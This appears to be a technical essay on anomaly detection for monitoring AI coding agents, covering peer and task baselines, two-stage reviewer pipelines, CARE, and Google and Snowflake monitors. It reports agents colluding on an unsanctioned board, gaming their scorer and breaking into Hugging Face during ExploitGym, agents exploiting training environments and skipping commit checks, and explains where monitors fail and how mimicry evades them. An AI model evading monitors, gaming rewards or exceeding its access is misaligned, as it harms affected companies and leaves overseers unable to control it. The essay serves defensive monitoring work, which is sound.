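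They illustrate the problem with an image of 15,625 pixels, nearly all close to black and about one in 1,000 white. A person would pick out the white pixels. But the near-black pixels are spread over a region of colour space 1,000 times larger than the region the white pixels occupy, so the two groups have the same density, and a density-based detector flags only one shade of dark grey. A harmful command that agents run rarely, but always with the same wording, could be just as hard to find, because its few past occurrences lie at a single point, where the density is therefore high.

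These proofs rule out a guarantee, but they don't show that any particular embedding fails. Le Lan and Dinh constructed their changes of scale to mislead a detector, and they acknowledge that developers rarely design features that way. Their formula applies only to continuous measurements, but they note that arbitrary choices about tokens and categories can have a similar effect for text. For example, a baseline might count reading a private key and reading a source file as the same kind of action.

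*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayes' rule to make a related argument about out-of-distribution data, meaning data from a different source than the baseline. In its simplest example, normal values follow a bell curve around 0 and out-of-distribution values follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An exact model of the normal values rates −2 and 2 as equally unusual, although nearly all out-of-distribution values are positive. Its AUC works out at about 0.86. A model that wrongly places normal values far below zero ranks larger values as more unusual and achieves 0.92, the best possible AUC in this example.

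The same thing happened with real images. When the researchers deliberately made a model of normal image features less accurate, it became steadily better at detecting unfamiliar images. In another test, they trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to try to detect dogs. The AUC was 0.54, close to guessing, because the network's training had not required it to tell cats from dogs.

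Useful features don't help much unless the operator knows which ones they are. Restricting the distance calculation to the features that best separated normal from unfamiliar images raised the AUC by more than 0.1 on average, but the best features for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others. Tuning a detector to find data leaks might likewise make it worse at finding destructive deletions. These experiments all used images, so the numbers don't apply to commands. Data from an unfamiliar source also isn't necessarily harmful, so even a flawless out-of-distribution detector would raise an alert on the first day of a database migration.

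Le Lan and Dinh suggest dividing the density of normal data by the density of a second, "background" distribution. A change of scale affects both densities equally, so it cancels out. The operator must choose the background, which amounts to guessing what anomalies look like, and that guess can be too narrow. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network correctly put bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

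### An ordinary command with the wrong purpose

Suppose the web shop's history contains 300 reverts, three of which removed something the shop needed. A detector that flagged all 300 reverts would have a precision of 1%.

The text of the command doesn't show what makes it harmful, as with the deletion of the build directory that held a colleague's measurements. This command is harmful because of what the latest change contains and because the developer asked for working tests, not for the old discount rules.

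An agent that misunderstands its task can take harmful actions that look normal without intending to hide anything. An adversary who knows how the detector works can also make an attack resemble normal behaviour. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) showed this for detectors of the time.

### A bad habit in the baseline

*Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) states the usual assumption that, in most real settings, the chance of an anomaly is only slightly above zero. This is reasonable for anomalies, which are rare almost by definition, but harmful actions need not be rare.

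The command `git commit --no-verify` saves a change while skipping checks that the project would otherwise run before a commit. If agents get used to adding this option whenever a check is slow, they will eventually save a password or a broken file that the check would have stopped. Suppose 5% of the commands in the held-out sample are such commits and the operator sets the threshold at the 99th percentile. Only 1% of the sample can score above it, so at least four in five of these commits would go unflagged even if they had the highest scores.

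Training the model can also contaminate a baseline, as refitting can. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, in one OpenAI training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment when their intended tools were missing or broken. Some received a reward for it, including one that was supposed to recreate a program but gained access to the original and copied the answer. A baseline built from the later part of that run would contain more of this behaviour than one built from the beginning. The reported facts don't show how common it became, so it isn't clear whether a detector would have treated it as normal.

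An operator could remove bad sessions before building the baseline, but recognising them requires a judgement about harm, which the anomaly detector was supposed to make unnecessary. The operator does get one chance to catch commits that skip the checks, because the first one will probably look unusual. If someone investigates that alert and forbids the option, skipping the checks won't become a habit.

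### Many agents going wrong together

An operator without a trustworthy record of past behavior can compare hundreds of agents working at the same time. The detector gives the highest score to the agent that behaves least like the rest. This makes sense if agents go wrong independently. If each of 1,200 agents had a 1% chance of misbehaving, about 12 would misbehave and the other 1,188 would define what is normal. But copies of the same model share tendencies, and they may run into the same obstacle or influence one another, so many could misbehave in the same way and make that behavior look normal.

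In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three found during six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety group Redwood Research.

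OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of these took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible by mistake and were trying to learn how to fool the program that scored them. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined, though some perhaps only briefly.

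A simple peer score is −ln *p*, where *p* is the share of the group that behaves the same way as the agent. The table gives this score for three possible groups, assuming that *p* is 90% in the smallest group and that OpenAI launched 20,000 agents.

| Comparison group | Share that took part | Score for taking part | Score for staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 533 agents already on the board | 90% | 0.1 | 2.3 |
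| About 1,200 agents that used the board | 58% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 20,000 agents launched | 3.5% | 3.4 | 0.04 |

In the two smaller groups, a peer comparison would have given higher anomaly scores to the agents that stayed out of the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not test such a detector, so this is inferred from the participation figures. Those figures are approximate because the investigators had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and they describe these agents as often unreliable.

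Taking part in the message board would have looked unusual if the operator had compared each agent with all the launched agents. An operator who didn't know about the board would also have had no reason to group its members together. But operators have good reasons to group agents that have similar tasks, run at the same time or contact the same services, and each of these choices could have concentrated the participants in one group. Whether detection fails therefore depends on the grouping, which the operator has to choose without knowing which agents will go wrong together.

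Anomaly detection partly worked in this incident. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first noticed the intrusion through its own anomaly-detection pipeline. The pipeline uses language models to separate security signals from everyday noise, and a correlation between several signals revealed the attack. It monitored Hugging Face's systems, where the agents were intruders, so the number of other agents doing the same thing didn't matter. The company doesn't report how many false alarms the pipeline raised. It has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week.

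Inside OpenAI, several warnings came before the one that led to a full response. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives this sequence:

| Date | What drew attention | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report describes no immediate response |
| 27 June | A security tool reported a scan of network ports | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
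| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity made an internal software repository unavailable | Staff took the repository offline; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual calls to services that manage identities and access | Staff investigated, stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and later activity on OpenAI's own systems triggered the 19 July alert. The June alert is the clearest example of the difference between unusual and harmful behaviour. The tool correctly detected unusual behaviour, and staff traced it to its source but judged that it didn't require stopping the test. A port scan may have seemed normal in a test of hacking skills. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

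OpenAI also claims that the safeguards it uses in its products, which were not active in the test, would have flagged the incident as unsafe. According to CyberScoop, the company later ran its automatic review system on a set of agent runs from the incident. Judging what an agent does avoids the peer problem, but OpenAI was testing its own product on a case it already knew to be harmful.

### Comparing an action with its task

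Harmful actions may look normal because the baseline is too broad. A revert may be normal for the web shop but unusual for an agent fixing a test. *Adaptive graph-based algorithms for conditional anomaly detection and semi-supervised learning* (2026) defines conditional anomaly detection as finding unusual values of some variables given the values of the others, which form the context. *Out of Context* (2026) argues that most existing methods ignore context and combine different operating conditions into a single definition of normal. For coding agents, the most useful context is the task, and Advani's detector, which compares a session with its task, is one attempt to use it.

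Suppose the web shop has records of 1,000 sessions. The score is again −ln *p*, where *p* is now the share of sessions that contain a revert.

| Task | Sessions | Sessions with a revert | Score for a revert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo a bad release | 100 | 30 | 1.2 |
| Fix a bug or a test | 900 | 2 | 6.1 |
| All tasks together | 1,000 | 32 | 3.4 |

A detector that ignores the task gives every revert a score of 3.4. One that takes the task into account gives 6.1 to the revert that restored the old discount rules and 1.2 to routine reverts, so the operator has a better chance of catching the harmful one and gets fewer false alarms. But a score of 6.1 only means the action is unusual for the task. If the latest change had caused the bug, reverting it could have been the right fix.

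A narrower baseline has less data behind it. Splitting the 1,000 sessions across 20 types of task and 10 repositories would leave an average of five per group. A normal action that occurs in 10% of a group's sessions would have a 59% chance of being absent from all five, and would then look new when it next occurred. *Wisdom of the Contexts* (2021) cites a 2016 method designed for contexts with few examples. An operator can also merge similar groups, but each merger broadens what counts as normal.

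Someone or something also has to identify the task, which can be hard because a request to "tidy up the project" could cover almost anything, and a developer may switch to a different task halfway through a session. The task has to come from the user's request, not from the files the agent reads, because an instruction planted in a file could otherwise change what counts as normal.

A language model could do this work, but models seem to have difficulty using context. *SmartBench* (2026) tests language models on records from smart homes. The models were better at finding device states that were wrong in any situation than at finding those that were wrong only in context, where most models had an F1 of 0.67 or lower. The records that required context were also longer, which may explain part of the gap, and smart homes are very different from software projects.

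Conditioning on the task doesn't help detect habits that agents share, such as skipping the checks in most bug fixes. It could have made detection harder in the ExploitGym test, where the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. A baseline restricted to such tasks would probably have contained a larger share of agents that joined the attack than a baseline of every agent OpenAI launched, so joining would have received a lower anomaly score.

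## Combining anomaly scores with rules and reviewers

When a detector flags a revert as unusual for its task, the operator still has to find out whether the revert was a mistake. An LLM or a person could review every session, but that is slow and expensive. Many systems therefore work in two stages. A fast detector scores everything the agents do, and a reviewer examines only the sessions that score above a threshold. Trajectory Guard would be fast enough for the first stage. In Advani's tests, it took 32 ms per session, while the LLM reviewers took more than half a second.

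### What a second stage can fix

Suppose the company whose agents run 2,500 sessions a day, 10 of them harmful, uses an anomaly score that flags 7 of the harmful sessions and 5% of the harmless ones. A reviewer then recognises 90% of the harmful sessions it receives and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. The table shows the results for an average day.

| Design | Sessions reviewed | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision | Recall |
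|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 0 | 7 | 125 | 5% | 70% |
| Reviewer alone | 2,500 | 9 | 50 | 15% | 90% |
| Score, then reviewer | 132 | 6.3 | 2.5 | 72% | 63% |
| Score, then perfect reviewer | 132 | 7 | 0 | 100% | 70% |

Adding the reviewer to the score removes nearly all the false alarms but lowers recall. If the score has recall *R*₁ and the reviewer has recall *R*₂, the combined recall is *R*₁*R*₂, which can never exceed *R*₁. Here it is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Even a perfect reviewer would miss the three harmful sessions that the score didn't flag, because it never receives them. If the score ignores the task, those sessions could easily include the revert that restored the old discount rules.

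The combination is also more precise than the reviewer alone, because the reviewer has fewer harmless sessions to misjudge. This gain depends on the two stages making different mistakes, but both may wrongly flag a harmless session that contains a very strange command. If the reviewer wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless sessions it received, precision would be only 20%.

An operator can reduce missed cases by also sending sessions to the reviewer for reasons other than their anomaly score. For example, a rule could forward every session that pushes to the live site. The operator could also forward 100 randomly chosen sessions a day from those the score didn't flag. In this example, the reviewer would find a harmful one about every nine days. That would prevent little harm, but over several months it would give a rough estimate of how many harmful sessions the score misses.

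*ClawSentry* (2026) describes an agent security monitor with three levels of review, and its test results give an idea of how much reviewing a staged design can save. In 300 test runs, the first level processed 8,310 events. It passed 1,036 of them (12%) to the second level, and only 114 (1.4% of all events) led to a request for the third. These counts don't show how many attacks the first level let through.

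### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, which was in private preview in September 2026, works in stages. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, statistical methods and small machine-learning models first look for outliers. A second layer examines the flagged sessions and explains its verdict in plain language, and a third examines individual tool calls and their parameters. The second layer uses a language model, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*.

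Help Net Security illustrates the process with an agent that manages an inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its `list_inventory` tool repeatedly, starting from a different position each time, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails or breaks an explicit rule. The first layer flags the session because it contains so many similar calls. The language model then classifies the exchange as systematic scraping (bulk copying of data). The resulting alert is rated critical, with a probability of 95%, and includes recommended measures such as limiting the user's access to the tool.

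The request in this example may have been harmless despite the alert. An employee taking stock might make the same request, and nothing in the description shows that this user had no right to see the catalogue. The 95% is also easy to misread as the chance that the request was malicious. Google Cloud's developer documentation defines a confidence score, apparently the same number, as the likelihood that a session contains a "true anomaly", which can still be harmless.

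The service covers only agents built with Google's Agent Development Kit for Python and deployed on Agent Runtime, Google's hosting service. Their logs must include prompts and responses and be stored in the United States. The operator must also enable the analysis for each agent. A company could build a coding agent that meets these conditions, but Claude Code or Codex CLI on a developer's laptop would not qualify.

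Google also combines the service with a separate product that detects known threats. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*, this product checks for connections to known malicious addresses and for reverse shells, which give someone remote control of a machine. It may catch an attack even if the session doesn't look unusual.

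Neither Google's overview nor Help Net Security's article gives a precision, recall or false positive rate for Agent Anomaly Detection. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list no wider release through 23 November. A Google engineer told Help Net Security that customers will be able to write their own detectors and test them on past traffic. Customers could then measure accuracy themselves if they have a set of labelled past sessions.

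### Reviewers without a baseline

A language model can also look for harmful behaviour without any record of what agents normally do. OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents for behaviour that doesn't fit what the user wanted. In March 2026 it reported that five months of this monitoring had covered tens of millions of sessions and produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts. That is about seven a day, or at most one per 10,000 sessions, which is few enough for people to check every one. But the number of alerts doesn't show how many were correct or how many harmful sessions the monitoring missed.

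Snowflake, a cloud data company, has described its detector in two undated posts. One seems to be earlier, because it covers a test before the detector could block anything in production, while the other describes a system in daily use. The earlier post covers 610 sessions that the detector flagged as possible misuse of an agent for hacking. Reviewers confirmed 21 as misuse, judged two to be possible cases, and found that 561 were authorised engineering or security work. The other 26 needed more context.

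Precision in that test was therefore 3.4%, or 8% if all 28 undecided cases were real. Most of the authorised sessions involved work that resembles an attack, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. Snowflake found that neither the techniques in a session nor the model's confidence could replace knowledge of the context. It also warns that these figures don't measure accuracy in production, partly because the detector had selected the sessions. The figures also can't show how many cases the detector missed, because the test included only sessions it had selected.

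The later post describes Dangerous Agent Activity Detection, a system that covers both misuse by people and agents that exceed their instructions. A small model screens every session, and a more capable model then reassesses the flagged ones with added context, such as the user's role and permissions. Snowflake does not mention a learned baseline, so the first stage appears to select sessions that look dangerous rather than unusual.

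| | Earlier post | Later post |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Hacking by users | Misuse by users, overreach by agents |
| Sessions tested | 610 flagged sessions | About 6,000 from security testers and 12,000 from engineers |
| Result | 21 confirmed, 561 authorised | No alerts for testers; 3 engineers flagged, 1 case confirmed |
| Production use | Not yet blocking actions | About 18,000 sessions a day, under 0.2% flagged |

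In the confirmed case, an agent had terminated a process for all users of a shared cloud workspace. The other two engineers were doing ordinary development that looked like network mapping. One real case in three is much better than one in 29, but three flagged people are too few to estimate a rate. The two results also aren't directly comparable, because the earlier test counted sessions rather than people. The current system flags fewer than 36 sessions a day, and Snowflake doesn't report how many turn out to be real.

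The added context made the biggest difference for the security testers. The system first found risky activity by all of them, but raised no alerts once it took their authorisation into account. Such context can also lead a system or reviewer to excuse too much, as it did when OpenAI staff let the ExploitGym test continue after the port scan in June.

Snowflake also had three language models independently review every session in the trial, including those the system had judged harmless, to look for cases the first stage might have missed. People examined the cases on which the models disagreed. This is a much stronger check than reviewing only flagged sessions, though it would miss any harmful session that all three models considered harmless. Snowflake doesn't report how many missed cases it found.

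A reviewer's technical failures can also cause missed cases. If a model returns an unreadable answer and the software counts it as "no problem found", a harmful session can pass without being judged. Snowflake's earlier detector records such answers as failures and queues those it can retry.

### CARE: rules first, reviewer second

A two-stage check can also run before each action. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a system that checks an agent's shell commands and sends only the doubtful ones to an LLM reviewer. It first converts the command to a standard form, removing outer layers such as a shell started inside another shell, and splits it into its parts. It then calculates four risk scores between 0 and 1, based on what the program does (*s*₁), which paths it touches (*s*₂), whether it matches any of 139 patterns of dangerous commands (*s*₃), and how the command is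 structured (*s*₄). The total is

0.3*s*₁ + 0.3*s*₂ + 0.3*s*₃ + 0.1*s*₄.

CARE allows commands that score below 0.15 and blocks those that score 0.35 or more. For scores in between, it blocks the command immediately if it finds strong evidence of danger, such as access to a file containing secrets. Otherwise the LLM reviewer decides, with instructions to block if uncertain. In one example, a command would have set up a script to run whenever the shell closed. Its first score was 0.6 and the others were zero, so the total was 0.18. The command therefore went to the reviewer, which correctly blocked it.

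The total is a risk score, not an anomaly score, so a dangerous command gets the same total whether the agents run it every day or have never run it before.

The main test used 220 dangerous and 329 harmless commands. For a second test, Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote 600 commands in response to requests for attacks, and the researchers ran them in an isolated container. The last column shows the share of these 600 commands that got past the guard and succeeded.

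| Guard | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Average delay | Attack commands that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 ms | 75% |
| 22 text patterns | 17% | 0% | 0.29 | 0.01 ms | 73% |
| OpenClaw4Layer (rules) | 57% | 0.3% | 0.73 | 0.02 ms | 56% |
| LLM reviewer for every command | 67% | 11% | 0.73 | 46 ms | 51% |
| Granite Guardian (IBM's safety model) | 82% | 46% | 0.66 | 17 ms | 26% |
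| CARE without its reviewer | 76% | 1.8% | 0.85 | 0.3 ms | 37% |
| CARE with its reviewer | 76% | 0.9% | 0.86 | 2.3 ms | 53% |

The paper refers to 12 baselines, but two of these are the versions of CARE. In the main test, both versions had a higher F1 than any of the other ten. Granite Guardian let through the fewest attack commands in the second test, but it blocked nearly half of the harmless commands in the main test.

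CARE's reviewer contributed little in the main test. It received 23 of the 549 commands and changed the results only by clearing three of the six false alarms, all of them harmless file transfers. A difference that small could be due to chance. In the second test, the reviewer made CARE less safe because it approved some commands that the risk scores alone would have blocked. The share of attack commands that succeeded rose from 37% to 53%, an increase of 91 of the 600 commands. The researchers suggest this may be because Qwen3-Coder-30B both wrote and reviewed these commands.

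The false positive rate would probably also be higher than 0.9% on new kinds of work. It was between 8% and 13% on three other sets of commands, though some of the harmless commands in the pool for these tests contained words that made them look dangerous. But CARE interfered little with a set of 300 harmless tasks, of which the agent solved 57.3% without a guard, 57.0% with CARE and 36.7% with Granite Guardian.

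CARE evaluates each command without using the user's request or the agent's earlier actions, so it can't distinguish a harmful `git revert HEAD` from a routine one or detect an attack spread over several commands that each look harmless. For those cases, the operator needs a detector that uses the whole session.

### Several weak signals on one computer

The security software company Elastic describes a case from July 2026 in which analysts had to combine many alerts. A developer was using Claude Code on a Mac, in part with permission requests turned off. One search for threats began with an internet domain with a bad reputation, and another with a group of alerts about suspicious behaviour. Both led to the same computer on 23 July. The analysts reconstructed a single sequence of events by tracing which processes Claude Code had started.

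| What the agent's processes did | Harmless explanation | Harmful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tried a web address until it responded, logged in and retrieved spending figures | Testing the developer's own dashboard | Contacting an attacker's server or using an exposed service |
| Opened a tunnel that made a program on the laptop reachable from the internet | Using the dashboard from elsewhere | Giving an outsider access |
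| Created startup entries to keep the tunnel running | Keeping the dashboard online | Keeping access after a restart |
| Searched for certain running programs | Checking that the services still worked | Looking for security software |

No single rule covered the whole sequence. The search for running programs was a minor event on its own, and another rule that fired on this computer also reacts to routine commands such as `git status`. Elastic uses alerts from rules like that one mainly as context for more serious alerts. Together, the alerts showed that someone had made a private application reachable from the internet and arranged for it to stay reachable.

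They didn't show why, and Elastic leaves both explanations open. Adding up the alerts wouldn't settle the question, because a developer who wanted to use the dashboard from home could have caused all four events. The alerts were still worth investigating under either explanation, because passwords appeared in commands and the tunnel could have exposed the application to strangers.

The alerts came from rules and reputation lists, not from a baseline of the developer's own sessions. Anomaly scores could be added to such a case too. If the developer had never opened a tunnel before, a high score would be a reason to review the session sooner, but it would fit both explanations equally well.

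### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

A check before each action delays the agent, but the delay can be very short. In a session of 40 shell commands, CARE would add about a tenth of a second in total. The LLM reviewer that checked every command would add about two seconds, and the slowest model in the comparison, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, would add about 18 seconds. These models read one command at a time on powerful hardware. A reviewer that reads the whole session before each action would take longer.

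Blocking also interrupts legitimate work. If the company with 100,000 actions a day used CARE on all of them, and CARE's error rates stayed the same, CARE would block about 8 of the 10 harmful actions and 910 harmless ones. With 40 actions per session and independent errors, about 31% of sessions would have at least one harmless action blocked. If actions are reviewed later instead, false alarms take up an analyst's time, but the agents can keep working.

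Reviewing an action afterward can't undo an upload or restore a directory that has no backup. *Cadence* (2026) describes monitors for coding agents that use a language model to inspect the session every few steps while the agent carries on. The agent doesn't have to wait for each inspection, but a serious mistake can become irreversible before the inspection ends. If an agent acts every five seconds and an inspection takes 30 seconds, the agent can take six more actions before it ends.

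Waiting gives a detector more evidence. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) compares a detector that remembers earlier steps with a simpler one based on the Mahalanobis distance, using 1,002 agent runs with inserted failures. The detection rate of the detector with memory was 0.09 higher when at most three steps followed the failure and 0.40 higher when at least nine did. An operator who relied on the larger advantage would often learn of a failure many steps too late to prevent it.

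*ClawSentry* provides some evidence for acting early. It inspects skills, the add-on packages that extend an agent, before the agent can use them. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time when it refused suspicious packages, 10.5% when it gave the agent feedback during the run, and 24.6% when it only gave a warning. Early blocking therefore had a clear advantage only over warnings. *ClawSentry* still recommends monitoring the run itself, because a package can look harmless when inspected and cause harm later in the session.

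Several of Google's agent products compromise between the two approaches. Agent Anomaly Detection works outside the live session, but an application can retrieve its findings and block the agent's next tool calls. In the inventory example, the block would come too late if the agent had already copied the catalogue. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes another product, in which a language model checks tool calls against an organisation's policies before they run. According to Google Cloud, this product also checks by default whether a call matches the user's request, and turning that check off weakens protection against instructions planted in the material an agent reads.

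Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* describes a fast set of rules and a language model that inspect the Gemini assistant's commands, scripts and file edits before they run. Another agent is designed to ask the user for confirmation before high-impact actions.

An operator of coding agents could similarly distinguish actions by whether they can be undone. Blocking makes most sense for uploads, deletions outside the project and changes to the live database, where a short delay does little harm compared with the possible damage. Edits to files under version control are easy to reverse, so a later review is usually enough, and the reviewer can then consider the test results and the rest of the session.

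### Does an anomaly score help a reviewer?

To measure what an anomaly score adds, researchers would need to give the same reviewer two equal-sized sets of sessions, one with the highest scores and one chosen at random, and compare how many harmful sessions the reviewer finds in each. They could also have the reviewer read every session to measure how many harmful ones the selection misses. None of the studies described so far makes this comparison. TraceAegis improved the results of five language models by adding rules learned from normal sessions, but these were explicit rules about fixed workflows, not a score that selected sessions for review.

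*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* comes closest, with an anomaly detector that uses measurements of an agent's behaviour and passes suspicious cases to an LLM reviewer. The first analysis assumed the reviewer would detect 90% of failures and wrongly flag 2% of normal cases, the same rates as in the example at the start of this section. In a later test on 161 prompts, a real reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, detected 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of normal cases.

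With the measured rates, the system still saved as many reviewer calls, but "detection recovery", as *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* calls it, fell from 82% to 43%. In the earlier example, the same change would reduce precision from 72% to 37% and recall from 63% to 38%. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model, and a current one might do much better. The result shows how much a two-stage system depends on its reviewer, but not whether the anomaly score selected better cases than random selection would have.

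An operator could test this on its own agents. Each day, the reviewer would receive the 50 highest-scoring sessions and 50 random ones, mixed together and without their scores, and a person would check the reviewer's alerts. At a rate of 10 harmful sessions in every 2,500, the random group would contain about one harmful session every five days, so the test would have to run for months.
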